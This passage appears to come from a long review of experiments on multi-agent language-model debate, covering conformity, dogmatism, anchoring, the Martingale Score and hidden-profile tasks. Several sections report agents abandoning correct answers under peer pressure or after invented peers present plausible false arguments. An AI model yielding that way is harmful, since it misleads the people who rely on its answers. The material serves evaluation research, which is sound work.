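The published counts allow a rough estimate of the effect of seeing peers' answers. In 1,094 cases the agent kept its answer when alone but changed it after seeing its peers' answers, and in 581 cases it changed its answer when alone but kept it after seeing theirs. If peers had no effect, the two numbers should be about equal. Seeing peers' answers therefore added only 513 changes on balance, or about ten percentage points. In some of the 581 cases, peers may have reassured the agent, in which case their true effect is larger. Asking every agent to reconsider alone a second time would give a better estimate.

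### Varying how many peers are right

Another experiment by Hao and colleagues leaves much less room for chance. For each of 250 questions, they picked an agent that had answered wrongly and kept its answer when alone. They then used the answer key to make up four sets of answers from four peers, and showed each agent all four sets, keeping everything else the same.

| Peers with the right answer | Agents that then answered correctly |
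|---|---|
| None of four | 5.6% |
| One of four | 14.0% |
| Two of four | 61.2% |
| Three of four | 89.2% |

The question and the agent's first answer were the same in every version, so the peers' answers must have caused nearly all of the rise. The first two rows differ only in the fourth peer's answer, and the other three peers back the same wrong answer in both. One right answer against a wrong majority therefore helped in about 8% of cases, while the big improvements came when there was no longer a wrong majority.

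Following the majority works well if most peers are right, but the agents that most needed correcting rarely had such peers. In the real groups, 49% of the agents that were wrong and stable had no peer with the right answer, and only 11% had a correct majority among their peers.

Of the 920 wrong agents with at least one right peer, 38% adopted the right answer, while 20% of the 1,466 right agents adopted a wrong one. But right agents tended to have more peers who agreed with them. After adjusting for that, Hao and colleagues estimated rates of 33% for corrections and 24% for errors when agents saw only answers, and 40% and 32% when they also saw reasoning. Right answers therefore influenced agents somewhat more than wrong ones did, contrary to the assumption behind the martingale theorem.

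Agents that gave the right answer were most likely to abandon it when no peer agreed with them. They did so 68% of the time after seeing the others' answers, and 96% of the time after also reading their reasoning. When three peers agreed, the figure was about 6% in both conditions. Only 98 cases involved a lone right agent, but these are the cases that pluralism is meant to protect.

### Better individuals, the same vote

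Individual agents became more accurate as they saw more of their peers' work, but the group's majority answer did not. The table shows individual accuracy on the questions that divided the group. For majority voting, it shows accuracy and the number of tokens used over all 4,900 questions. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes.

| | Individual accuracy | Majority accuracy | Tokens per question |
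|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 36.88% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Self-reflection | 42.17% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Answers only | 44.48% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Full reasoning | 45.87% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Full reasoning and self-reflection tie at 77.35% accuracy, although full reasoning uses 57% more tokens. The majority was right only under full reasoning in 107 cases and only under self-reflection in another 107. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −0.59 to +0.59 percentage points, so a small effect in either direction is possible.

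Individual accuracy can improve without improving the accuracy of the majority vote, because only some changes of mind alter the majority. Suppose two groups of five agents each start with three right answers. In one group, both mistaken agents switch to the right answer. In the other, one agent switches from the right answer to the wrong one, which now has a majority. The groups have seven right answers in total, up from six, but only one group still votes for the right answer.

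Debate with full reasoning scored 1.1 points higher than a vote on the agents' first answers, but asking the agents to think again separately gave the same gain. An evaluator who made only the first comparison would have credited the gain to the debate.

### Good arguments, bad arguments and empty ones

The main experiment can't show what about peers' reasoning moves an agent. Hao and colleagues therefore invented a single peer that backed a wrong answer, and varied how it presented that answer. They used 500 cases drawn from questions on which GPT-4o had seemed prone to give up right answers, so the rates are much higher than in ordinary debate. In the table, "generic" text is praise for how well an option fits the question, with no discussion of the question itself.

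| What the peer presented | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible false argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

All three models were more likely to adopt the wrong answer after reading the false argument than after reading the generic text, which suggests that an argument's content affects them. Compared with a bare claim, the generic text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer and DeepSeek less likely. GPT-4o may respond partly to whether a text looks like an argument, or simply to its length, since the generic text was about 130 tokens longer than the claim.

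The set-up also inflates GPT-4o's rates. Each prompt told the agent that it had previously given the right answer, but in 247 of the 500 cases GPT-4o had answered wrongly. In 193 of those 247, the invented peer supported GPT-4o's real answer, so an agent that seemed to yield may have been returning to its own answer. Comparisons between rows are more reliable because every row uses the same 500 cases.

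An agent that falls for a plausible false argument still satisfies the responsiveness criterion.

### Telling agents not to conform

Hao and colleagues tried to reduce conformity by telling agents not to change an answer merely because other agents disagreed, and to change only for a concrete reason. They first gave this instruction to 294 agents that had the right answer, had kept it when alone and seemed likely to give in. The share that switched to a wrong answer fell from 53% to 39%, and accuracy rose by 14.6 points.

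But the experimenters had used the answer key to choose agents that were right, so anything that made them less likely to change their answers would have helped. In a more realistic trial, a statistical model used only the first-round answers to predict which agents would adopt a peer's answer, and the 20% of agents with the highest predicted risk received the instruction. Harmful adoption fell by 1.4 points, beneficial adoption by 2.1, and switches from one wrong answer to another by 5.5. Accuracy did not detectably change.

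The model predicted fairly well which agents would change their answers, but not which would change them for the worse. The agents' stated confidence helped little, because it averaged 99 out of 100 when they were right and 97 when they were wrong. A lower rate of conformity is therefore not an improvement in itself, and the designer still needs a way to check answers.

### How far the results vary by model

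Hao and colleagues repeated the main experiment with two other models. The table shows the results on MMLU-Pro. The rates of strict conformity for DeepSeek and Qwen were calculated from the published counts.

| | Changed when alone | Strict conformity among the rest | Corrections | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 29% | 349 | 295 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12% | 22% | 40 | 39 |
| Qwen3-Plus | 74% | 39% | 39 | 37 |

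Qwen3-Plus changed 74% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, but only 48% when it could see its peers' answers. Seeing those answers seems to have made it less likely to change its own. A study without the solo control would have reported the 48% as a high rate of peer influence.

Corrections were at least as common as new errors in all eight combinations of model and benchmark. Only GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro produced enough cases to rule out an even split, so the small advantage for corrections may not generalize. DeepSeek's agents disagreed on 141 of the 4,900 questions, so they had little to debate. Each group consisted of copies of one model and had a single exchange, so the experiment doesn't cover mixed groups or longer debates.

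### Debates that lower accuracy

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested mixed groups. They formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B, and compared the accuracy of a vote on the opening answers with that of a vote after two rounds of debate. Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and benchmark, including all ten on commonsense questions. The largest fall, from 40% to 28% on MMLU, was in a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents. The largest gain, from 57.8% to 63.4%, was also on MMLU, in the group with one of each model. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error.

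Accuracy fell in 15 of the 21 combinations with mixed groups and in six of the nine with copies of one model, so mixing models did not prevent the damage. Pecher (2026) still argues in his master's thesis, *Social Reasoning in Machines*, that most debates lack variety. In his view, argument finds the truth when people with different biases attack one another's reasons, and copies that cooperate can't do this. He reports that debate improved accuracy when he chose suitably different models. The two results are compatible if the kind of difference matters, because a weak model adds variety but also more wrong answers.

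Wynn and colleagues also found that agents moved from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, whereas Hao and colleagues found the reverse. Differences in initial accuracy may explain part of this. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and agents abandon 10% of the right answers and correct 30% of the wrong ones. They make eight new errors and six corrections, even though a wrong answer was three times as likely to change as a right one. Hao and colleagues looked only at questions that divided the group, where 37% of first answers were right, so their agents had more errors to correct and fewer right answers to lose. Comparing the rates of each change shows whether agents can tell good answers from bad ones, while the counts show only whether accuracy rose or fell.

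Agents with the right answer in these debates were most likely to abandon it when no peer agreed with them, and Wynn and colleagues take this as a sign of social influence. It may be, but a question that only one agent gets right is usually hard, so the agent might have wavered anyway. The study has no self-reflection control, so it can't separate the two explanations. The experiment with invented peers supports social influence more directly. Wynn and colleagues also told agents that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer. This did not significantly reduce the number of right answers that agents abandoned, and in many cases they abandoned more.

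### Disagreement collapse

The disagreement collapse rate in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* is the share of debates that do not end with every agent right, counting only debates that start with the agents divided and at least one of them right. The paper's negative agreement rate also measures how often individual agents abandon a correct position.

The study used Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B. In debates without a judge, groups of two had collapse rates of 55–63% on MMLU-Pro and 80–86% on common-sense questions. For groups of three, the rates were 27–37% and 43–52%. A pair with one correct agent has no majority to follow, so it can easily stay divided, which also counts as a collapse. The lower rates for groups of three therefore don't necessarily mean that larger groups are less sycophantic.

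Three copies of Qwen debating each other scored 72.1% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 66.5% for one copy. The study did not compare debate with a vote on the opening answers, so voting alone could account for the gain.

The experiments on personality are more informative, because the researchers changed the agents' agreeableness directly. They wrote eight sets of instructions, from a "troublemaker" that values independent reasoning to a "peacemaker" that seeks harmony even if accuracy suffers. Groups without a judge did worst when every agent was highly agreeable, and best when they mixed the two types. This fits the failure of Hao and colleagues' remedy, since a group also needs members willing to accept a correction.

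### Controls for the prompt as well as the peers

Bertalanič and Fortuna ran teams of ten copies of a small model over three rounds. Some teams debated, while others served as controls. They also used a self-reflection control, in which each agent reconsidered alone, and added a control for the length and form of the prompt, in which agents read other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems. The tasks were school mathematics with awkwardly large numbers (GSM-Hard) and five difficult subjects from MMLU, including physics and accounting (MMLU-Hard). All the figures except those for a single answer come from a vote of the ten agents.

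| | Single answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Reconsidering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

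Debate raised Qwen's accuracy on mathematics from 25.6% for a single answer to 58.8%, but the agents did better when they reconsidered alone, and better still after reading text about different problems. Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest that the unrelated text may have contained useful patterns of arithmetic. Debate was less accurate than reconsidering alone in all six comparisons, though the gaps for Llama could be chance, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. When the team made Qwen's answers more random, debate no longer trailed on MMLU-Hard, scoring 61.7% against 60.0% for reconsidering alone.

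The controls also change how to read the team's other measures, such as the vulnerability rate, which is the chance that an agent with a right answer gives a wrong one in the next round. For Qwen on mathematics, the rate was 6.9% in debate and 6.2% when agents reconsidered alone, so debate added little to it. Ministral's rate on the same task was 70%, and that group's collapse in accuracy is the clearest case of damage from peers in the study.

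The oracle gap is the share of questions that at least one agent gets right minus the share that the vote gets right. A large gap can come from varied answers rather than conformity, because ten agents whose answers to a four-option question vary will often include one that is right by luck. Bertalanič and Fortuna describe the gap as correct knowledge that the group discards through conformity, but on MMLU-Hard the gap for Qwen was larger when agents had no contact (21.0 points) than after debate (13.7 points).

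The length limit on answers caused some of the apparent damage from debate. With a limit of 350 tokens on MMLU-Hard, 82% of Ministral's answers in the last round of debate broke off before stating a result. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens cut debate's deficit from 26.3 points to 3.3.

### Large gains on logic puzzles

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* reports the strongest results in favour of debate. Its agents solve puzzles in which each character, called a player, is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who may do either. Working alone, each agent first assigns a role to every player. The agents then discuss the players one at a time, and each agent may revise its view of that player before the group moves on.

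| Players in the puzzle | Group accuracy before debate | Group accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.3% | 69.3% |
| 6 | 6.0% | 46.7% |
| 8 | 3.3% | 36.0% |

The study varied the number of agents, the mix of models, whether agents saw one another's confidence, the order of discussion, the number of passes through the puzzle, and the puzzle's difficulty. Strong models mattered most, and a varied mix helped a little when some of its members were strong. In a statistical analysis of 745 results, groups also did better if they were larger or began without a clear majority. Extra passes, visible confidence and the order of discussion made no significant difference.

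The researchers also set three requirements for a good debate. Inclusive deliberation means agents respond to one another's arguments and don't silence a minority. Rationale over assertion means agents change their positions because of valid arguments, not because other agents are confident or outnumber them. Advancement of understanding means agents correct errors through the exchange, not just by pooling guesses.

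Weaker models did badly on the first requirement. When the majority was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with the right answer in 34% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6%. These reversals were rare, but they were the changes most strongly associated with a correct final solution.

The study can't establish the third requirement, because no agents worked through the players alone. The debate procedure breaks a hard puzzle into small steps and gives each agent many more chances to think, and either could produce large gains without any peers. A stronger model such as GPT-5 also settled the role when the final vote was tied, but this can't explain all of the improvement, since the accuracy of individual agents on the four-player puzzles rose from 35% to 77%. Running agents through the same steps alone would show how much of this rise came from debate.

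### Questions without an answer key

All five of these studies use questions with known answers. Part of the method still works on a contested question, such as whether Miami should ban building along the coast. An experimenter can have each stakeholder agent reconsider alone, then show it the others' positions, then their reasons. The definitions of strict conformity and reasoning-only adoption don't depend on correctness, so the experimenter could count cases of both. If positions are on a graded scale, the definitions would have to specify how close an agent must come to a peer's position to have adopted it.

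The experimenter could not divide the changes into corrections and new errors, and the data of Hao and colleagues do not show whether conformity would also do more good than harm on questions of value. There is some reason to expect that it would not. A reliable peer's answer, even without reasons, is evidence on a factual question, but the private industry agent's opposition to the ban is much weaker evidence that the public agency's agent should oppose it too.

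The tie at 77.35% also matters less when a debate has purposes other than accuracy. Stakeholders may want to know which objections the group considered, and agents that reconsider separately can't answer one another's objections. Accuracy figures can't show whether agents in real debates answer them either.

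## Experiments on dogmatism and unmoved positions

An agent that keeps the same answer through five rounds of debate may be dogmatic. It may also be right, or it may be wrong but have faced only weak objections. The engagement score is zero in all three cases, so an evaluator needs other evidence to tell them apart.

### A test for dogmatism

A dogmatic agent differs from a steadfast one in how it would respond to a better argument. An experimenter can test this by putting the same agent in two situations. In one, its answer is right and a peer raises a flawed objection. In the other, its answer is wrong and a peer gives a valid correction of similar length and tone. The table shows invented rates at which three agents might change their answers.

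| | After a flawed objection | After a valid correction |
|---|---|---|
| Dogmatic agent | 3% | 5% |
| Steadfast agent | 5% | 80% |
| Easily swayed agent | 75% | 80% |

To tell whether an agent is dogmatic, steadfast or easily swayed, an experimenter has to test it with both flawed objections and valid corrections. Dogmatic and steadfast agents both reject flawed objections, and steadfast and easily swayed agents both accept valid corrections. In an ordinary debate, the experimenter doesn't control which kind of message an agent receives.

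The test also needs repeated trials. Hao and colleagues selected 145 cases in which the prompt attributed a correct answer to GPT-4o, and GPT-4o kept it both when it reconsidered alone and after it saw a wrong answer with no argument. When they reran these cases with new calls and different prompts, GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 45.5% of the time when it came with no argument and 72.4% of the time when it came with a plausible false one. The change of prompts may explain part of this, but holding firm twice was weak evidence that the agent would do so again.

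Contested questions have no answer key for telling which objections are flawed, but an experimenter can still keep a peer's conclusion fixed and vary the support for it. For the building ban in Miami, one version of the peer's message might include a new flood map and another only general remarks about safety. An open-minded agent should move further toward the peer's conclusion after seeing the map than after reading the general remarks.

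### Five readings of the same debates

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) measured how far agents' positions move on 50 opinion questions from international surveys, such as whether the West should increase its sanctions on Russia. The agents worked in committees of two or three. Some committees used copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some mixed three GPT-5.6 models, and others combined Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, which come from other developers.

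Each member first answered alone, choosing one of the survey's options and explaining its position in a paragraph. The members then replied to one another for four or five turns. A friendly instruction was to seek common ground, a hostile one was to stress-test every position, and a neutral turn had no instruction about tone. With each reply, a member also recorded its current option, its current position and how far it agreed with the message it was answering, but its peers saw only the reply.

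| Reading | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reported agreement | The member's own label for its reply, by tone | Strong agreement in 70.7–96.3% of friendly replies and 9.5–19.3% of hostile ones |
| Judged text | That label and the label from an outside model that reads the reply | Same label in 81.8–92.2% of replies |
| Change per turn | The member's option before and after a turn | Different in 4.1–5.2% of cases |
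| Answer probabilities | The probability of the member's option at consecutive turns | Above 90% on average, with little change |
| First against last | The member's opening option and its last one | Same in 92.2–96.6% of cases |

Tone therefore strongly affected what the agents said but had little apparent effect on their choices. The outside judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did not know the tone or the member's label, so the hostile replies really did read as less agreeable. However, Qian used only one wording for each tone, and 50 questions are a small sample.

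The labels describe agreement with a peer's message, which can differ from agreement about the question. In one debate, Terra and Inkling both completely rejected the claim that university matters more for boys than for girls. Under a hostile instruction, Terra criticised two of Inkling's reasons but still labelled its reply "strongly agree" because the two models shared the same conclusion. Committees that mixed models from different developers disagreed more openly. In two-member debates, they leaned towards disagreement in 43.7% of hostile replies, compared with 12.0% for copies of one model. Strong disagreement appeared in only 9 of 7,797 replies.

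Members may have kept their positions largely because they met little opposition. In the two-member debates, the peer's last message leaned towards disagreement in about 12% of sampled turns with copies of one model, 20% with the three GPT models and 26% with models from different developers. The published counts imply that members changed their option after such a message about 20% of the time in the GPT-only committees and 11% in the mixed ones, well above the overall rate of 4–5%.

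Most of these changes came from members that reported strong agreement with the objection. They switched every time in the GPT-only committees and 55% of the time in the mixed ones, though each figure is based on 20 turns or fewer. Members that kept disagreeing switched at most 3.1% of the time. These rates are weak evidence of what persuades an agent, because one that strongly agrees with an attack on its own answer can hardly keep that answer, and members were prompted to keep their reply and choice consistent.

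In one of the switches, Terra first answered that homosexuality is "not a moral issue". Inkling objected that, in a survey, this option could sound like avoiding the question of whether gay relationships are acceptable. Terra agreed and switched to "morally acceptable". Its moral view had hardly changed, but it now read the options differently. Qian suggests that agents need different information or tools to supply one another with missing considerations like this one, but has not tested the idea.

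### Forcing the agents to disagree

To supply the missing opposition, Qian reran 300 exchanges from the mixed committees and privately instructed one member to oppose the main conclusion of the message it was answering. The other member then leaned towards disagreement in 76.0% of replies, up from 25.7% in the original debates. But the other member changed its option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% originally, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

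Weak objections could also explain this result, which looks like dogmatism. In the original debates, 52.3% of the challengers' replies strongly agreed with the message they had to attack in the experiment, so many challengers were probably defending views they would not have chosen. For some positions, there may also be no good objection to hear. For example, one survey question was whether contraceptives should be available to everyone, married or not, and a member that answers yes may hear no good argument against it. The experiment did not vary the strength of the objections, so it cannot show whether the agents resisted them because they were weak.

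### Answer probabilities and neutral filler

An agent can become less sure of its answer without changing it. For Qwen and Inkling, Qian could measure how strongly each model favoured each option. In a separate request, Qian gave the model the same discussion and had it answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, then read the probabilities it assigned to the possible letters.

On average, the probability of the option a member already held rose from 92.1% to 95.5% between turns for Qwen and from 96.3% to 96.9% for Inkling. After a peer's objection, it rose by 3.0 percentage points for Qwen and fell by 1.3 for Inkling.

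These figures leave out the first turn, where the change was much larger. When the prompt contained only the question, Qwen gave its eventual opening choice a probability of 45.9%. Adding its opening answer to the prompt raised this to 93.0%. Inkling's probability rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. Part of the increase may be because the models had reasoned before writing their opening answers but could not reason when these probabilities were measured. Still, no peer's message had a comparable effect. The simulated Korean citizens also stopped changing sides when a line in the prompt restated their position. An agent may therefore seem dogmatic partly because its own earlier words are in the prompt.

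Probabilities close to 100% also leave little room to detect a change, so Qian used a more sensitive reading as well. The model saw the paragraph in which it had last stated its position and rated its agreement with it from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). If p(k) is the probability of rating k, the expected rating is

μ = Σ k × p(k).

A model that gives 7 a probability of 0.8 and 6 a probability of 0.2 has an expected rating of 6.8. Each model gave this rating twice, with prompts that differed only in the incoming message. One contained the peer's actual argument. The other contained neutral filler, a sentence about the moderator noting the time, repeated to about the same length. The effect of the argument is

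μ(argument) − μ(filler).

The filler is necessary because a model might lower its rating merely in response to longer text or a repeated question. Both prompts have these features, so subtracting one rating from the other removes their effect.

When both a peer and the member leaned towards disagreement, Qwen's rating was 6.74 after filler and 5.81 after the argument, while Inkling's ratings were 6.97 and 6.84. In the forced debates, the argument lowered Qwen's rating from 6.76 to 5.54 and Inkling's from 6.99 to 6.79. Qwen was therefore responding to its peers' arguments, even though it usually kept its option. Inkling's smaller drops suggest that it is more dogmatic, but weaker arguments or a tendency to give the highest rating could also explain them.

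Filler contains no argument, so this comparison can't show whether a model responds to the quality of an argument. A third prompt with an equally long but poor argument would help test this. The generic praise that Hao and colleagues wrote for wrong answers could serve as the poor argument.

### Hidden anchors

A stubborn agent should stay close to where it started. The Friedkin–Johnsen model represents this by taking DeGroot's model, in which agents average opinions, and adding a constant pull towards each agent's opening opinion. In both models, opinions can never move outside the range of the opening opinions, because an average always lies between the lowest and highest numbers in it. If three agents initially give a COVID diagnosis probabilities of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, none of them can ever go above 0.60.

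Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, found that real agents can break this bound. Three copies of a model diagnosed patients from a list of symptoms, choosing among 42 diseases and stating probabilities for their top five. Each agent read one neighbour's answer in each of five rounds. In a run with Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of the correct diagnosis, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, higher than any agent's opening value.

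They explain this with an anchor, a fixed belief that keeps pulling an agent towards itself whatever the neighbour says. If x is the agent's current probability, y the neighbour's and b the anchor, then

next x = x + α(y − x) + β(b − x),

where α is the strength of the neighbour's pull and β the strength of the anchor's. Suppose an agent is at 0.60, its neighbour at 0.50 and its anchor at 0.95, and both strengths are 0.3. The agent moves to 0.60 − 0.03 + 0.105 = 0.675, away from its neighbour and above both opening values. Setting β to zero gives DeGroot's model, and placing the anchor at the opening opinion gives the Friedkin–Johnsen model.

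Pokharel and Dantu estimated the anchor by fitting it to the recorded changes in probability. They do not show that it corresponds to anything inside the language model. To test the anchor, they fitted each opinion model to two of the three runs of a case and predicted the changes in the remaining run. In the table, a prediction score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average change, and a negative score is worse than that.

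| | Runs that left the opening range by more than 0.10 | Prediction score, better averaging model | Prediction score, anchor model | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 77% | 0.05 | 0.44 | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 57% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27% | 0.13 | −0.94 | 57% |

Llama was the only model that broke the bound often and by a wide margin, and the only one for which the anchor clearly improved the predictions. The anchor's estimated strength was similar for all three models, at 0.34 to 0.36. Llama's anchors lay far from its opening opinions, while the other two models' anchors lay close to theirs. The evidence is thin, since it comes from ten cases and the margin of error for an individual anchor's strength often included zero.

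Llama's agents moved the most, but if the anchors are real, much of that movement was not a response to their peers. Agents could then score high on engagement while barely responding to others. The experiment did not include a self-reflection control, which would test this directly because an anchored agent should drift to the same belief even with no neighbour.

An agent can also break the bound without being stubborn. As the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule showed, an agent at 0.6 should move to about 0.69, above both their opening beliefs, when an independent and equally reliable peer agrees with it. Averaging models rule out this sensible update.

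### Predictable changes of mind

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measures entrenchment by whether the change in an agent's belief is predictable from its earlier belief. Someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow already has a reason to be more confident today. A rational agent's belief should therefore be a martingale from its own point of view, meaning that the belief it expects to hold later, on average, equals the one it holds now. Such an agent can still get closer to the truth on average, since it doesn't know in advance which answer the evidence will favour.

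The score comes from an agent's beliefs about many questions. For each question, b is the probability the agent first gives to "yes" and Δb is the later change. A regression fits the line

Δb = M × b + constant,

and its slope, M, is the Martingale Score. If a bar marks an average over the questions,

M = Σ(Δb − mean Δb)(b − mean b) / Σ(b − mean b)².

Suppose four agents each start with beliefs of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on four questions.

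| Agent | Later beliefs | Martingale Score |
|---|---|---|
| Becomes more extreme | 0.10, 0.35, 0.65, 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Moves in no predictable direction | 0.30, 0.30, 0.50, 0.90 | 0 |
| Retreats towards 0.5 | 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 | −0.5 |
| Never moves | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 | 0 |

The beliefs of the agent in the top row change by −0.10, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.10. Its average starting belief is 0.5 and its average change is zero, so M = (0.03 + 0.005 + 0.005 + 0.03) / 0.20 = 0.35. Each time, the agent became surer of the answer it already leaned towards. Evidence should sometimes favour the other side, so an agent whose reasoning always strengthens its first impression is probably selecting or interpreting the evidence to suit it.

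The score cannot detect an agent that never changes its position, because such an agent gets a perfect 0. He and colleagues prove that rational updating implies an expected score of zero, but an agent can also score zero without updating rationally.

An agent that was initially underconfident can also get a positive score. Suppose an agent starts with 0.7 confidence in answers that are right 95% of the time, then works through the problem and moves to 0.95. Its changes are predictable and its score is positive, even though its reasoning improved its beliefs.

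He et al. tested six models on forecasts of real events, on opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and on whether a conference would accept a research paper. The table shows their published scores, averaged across models and prompts.

| | Reasoning alone | Debate between two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Opinions | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Paper acceptance | 0.06 | 0.14 |

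Scores were positive in 51 of the 54 settings where a model reasoned alone. From a regression over all the settings, He and colleagues conclude that debate reduces entrenchment, but the averages for paper acceptance suggest the opposite. The scores are also per step, and a step of private reasoning isn't the same as a turn in a debate. For forecasts, settings with scores further from zero tended to have less accurate predictions, but the study did not establish this link for paper acceptance.

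These debates are a poor guide to whether agents change their minds, because the two copies had to defend fixed, opposing sides. The beliefs came from a separate GPT-4o judge, which was told to give its own assessment as an independent observer after each step. The scores may therefore show how the arguments changed the judge's beliefs rather than the debaters'. An evaluator could apply the measure to multi-agent debate by using the agents' own stated probabilities, such as those in the diagnosis experiment.

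### Why GPT-4o changed so many more answers

GPT-4o changed more than a third of its answers when Hao and colleagues asked it to reconsider alone, while the members of Qian's committees nearly always kept theirs. The two experiments retained different questions and used different instructions, tasks and models.

Hao and colleagues counted only questions on which the copies of GPT-4o had disagreed, which tend to be those where its answer is least settled. On the graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 39% of its answers to these questions, more than twice its rate in the separate run on the whole set. The rate in that separate run roughly halved when the prompt simply asked it to answer again. Qian kept questions whether or not the members disagreed, and told the members not to change a position "merely because you were asked to report it". The selection of questions and the wording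 of the request may account for most of the gap.

The task probably matters too. GPT-4o changed 47% of its answers in mathematics but only 24% in history, perhaps because a repeated calculation can go wrong in a new place, while an opinion about women's education involves no calculation. The model matters at least as much, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed far fewer answers than GPT-4o when each reconsidered alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed far more. No experiment has varied all four factors together, so their separate contributions remain unknown.

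### How each measure treats an agent that is rightly firm

In the second group of the 20-40-50 example, Agent 2 was right to keep its answer of 40. Suppose it would have given up that answer if someone had found a real error in its working. The table compares Agent 2 with a dogmatic agent that also answered 40 but would never have given it up.

| Measure | Result for Agent 2 | Would the dogmatic agent differ? |
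|---|---|---|
| Reported agreement and judged text | Reasoned disagreement with Agent 1 | Not if it argues equally well |
| Change per turn, first against last | No change | No |
| Probability of its answer | High and steady | No |
| Rating of its earlier position, argument against filler | About the same after a flawed objection | Only after a sound objection |
| Anchor model | A pull towards its own answer | No |
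| Martingale Score, over many such questions | Zero if its confidence stays level, positive if its confidence grows | No |

Only the comparison with filler could tell the two agents apart, and only if one of the objections were sound. No objection to the answer 40 is sound, because 40 is correct. A debate in which an agent is right from the start therefore can't show whether it is steadfast or dogmatic. An evaluator has to look at how the same agent behaves on questions where it starts out wrong and a peer can show why.

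## Experiments on facts and viewpoints lost before consensus

An agent may keep a wrong answer because nobody tells it the fact that would change its mind. In most of the experiments described so far, all the agents had the same information, so they could offer each other arguments but no new evidence. Other experiments give each agent different facts and check whether the group combines them before it agrees.

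### Hidden profiles

The design, which psychologists call a hidden profile, comes from Stasser and Titus (1985), *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. In one of their examples, three people choose between A and B. There are eleven equally convincing facts, seven for A and four for B. Everyone knows all four facts for B and the same one fact for A. The other six facts for A are divided among them, two each. Each person therefore knows three facts for A and four for B, and prefers B. If they pooled all their facts, they would prefer A.

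Stasser and Titus argue that discussion often fails to do this because people mention only some of what they know, and a fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up. Suppose each person mentions any given fact they know with probability 0.3, independently of the others. A fact known to all three then comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66, and a fact known to one person with probability 0.3. On average the group hears:

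Facts for A: 0.66 + 6 × 0.3 ≈ 2.5  
Facts for B: 4 × 0.66 ≈ 2.6

The discussion slightly favours B, although nobody has conformed or argued badly. The same calculation would apply to AI agents that mention only part of what they know. Stasser and Titus also describe a second bias, people's tendency to recall and mention facts that support what they already prefer.

In Stasser and Titus's experiment, groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the others had four each. When every student read the full profiles, 83% of groups chose A. When each student read only two of A's good points, 18% did. Each group still had all eight points between them, and the instructions warned that members might have different information. In one version, the facts were divided so that the students' first preferences would split between B and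 C. Stasser and Titus expected this to provoke a fuller discussion, but these groups did no better. Disagreement among people who have all missed the same facts doesn't necessarily bring those facts out, which limits the argument for pluralism.

"Best" here means only that most of the group's information favoured A. But later work supports the idea that good decisions depend on whether unshared facts come up. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of the discussion on facts they all knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed unshared facts.

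### Language models with different facts

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) adapts the design into HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks. In one task, four agents must choose where to evacuate a village. All four know that East Town has shelter and volunteers, that West City has hotels with supplies, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also has one private fact: the river is just below the bridge to West City, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, or a fire has blocked that truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

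Nobody tells the agents that their information differs. The table shows the share of individuals who chose correctly. The first two rows cover the three tasks that Li and colleagues also gave to 24 groups of people, and the last row covers all 65 tasks.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | Alone with all the facts | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% | 54% |
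| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% | 31% |
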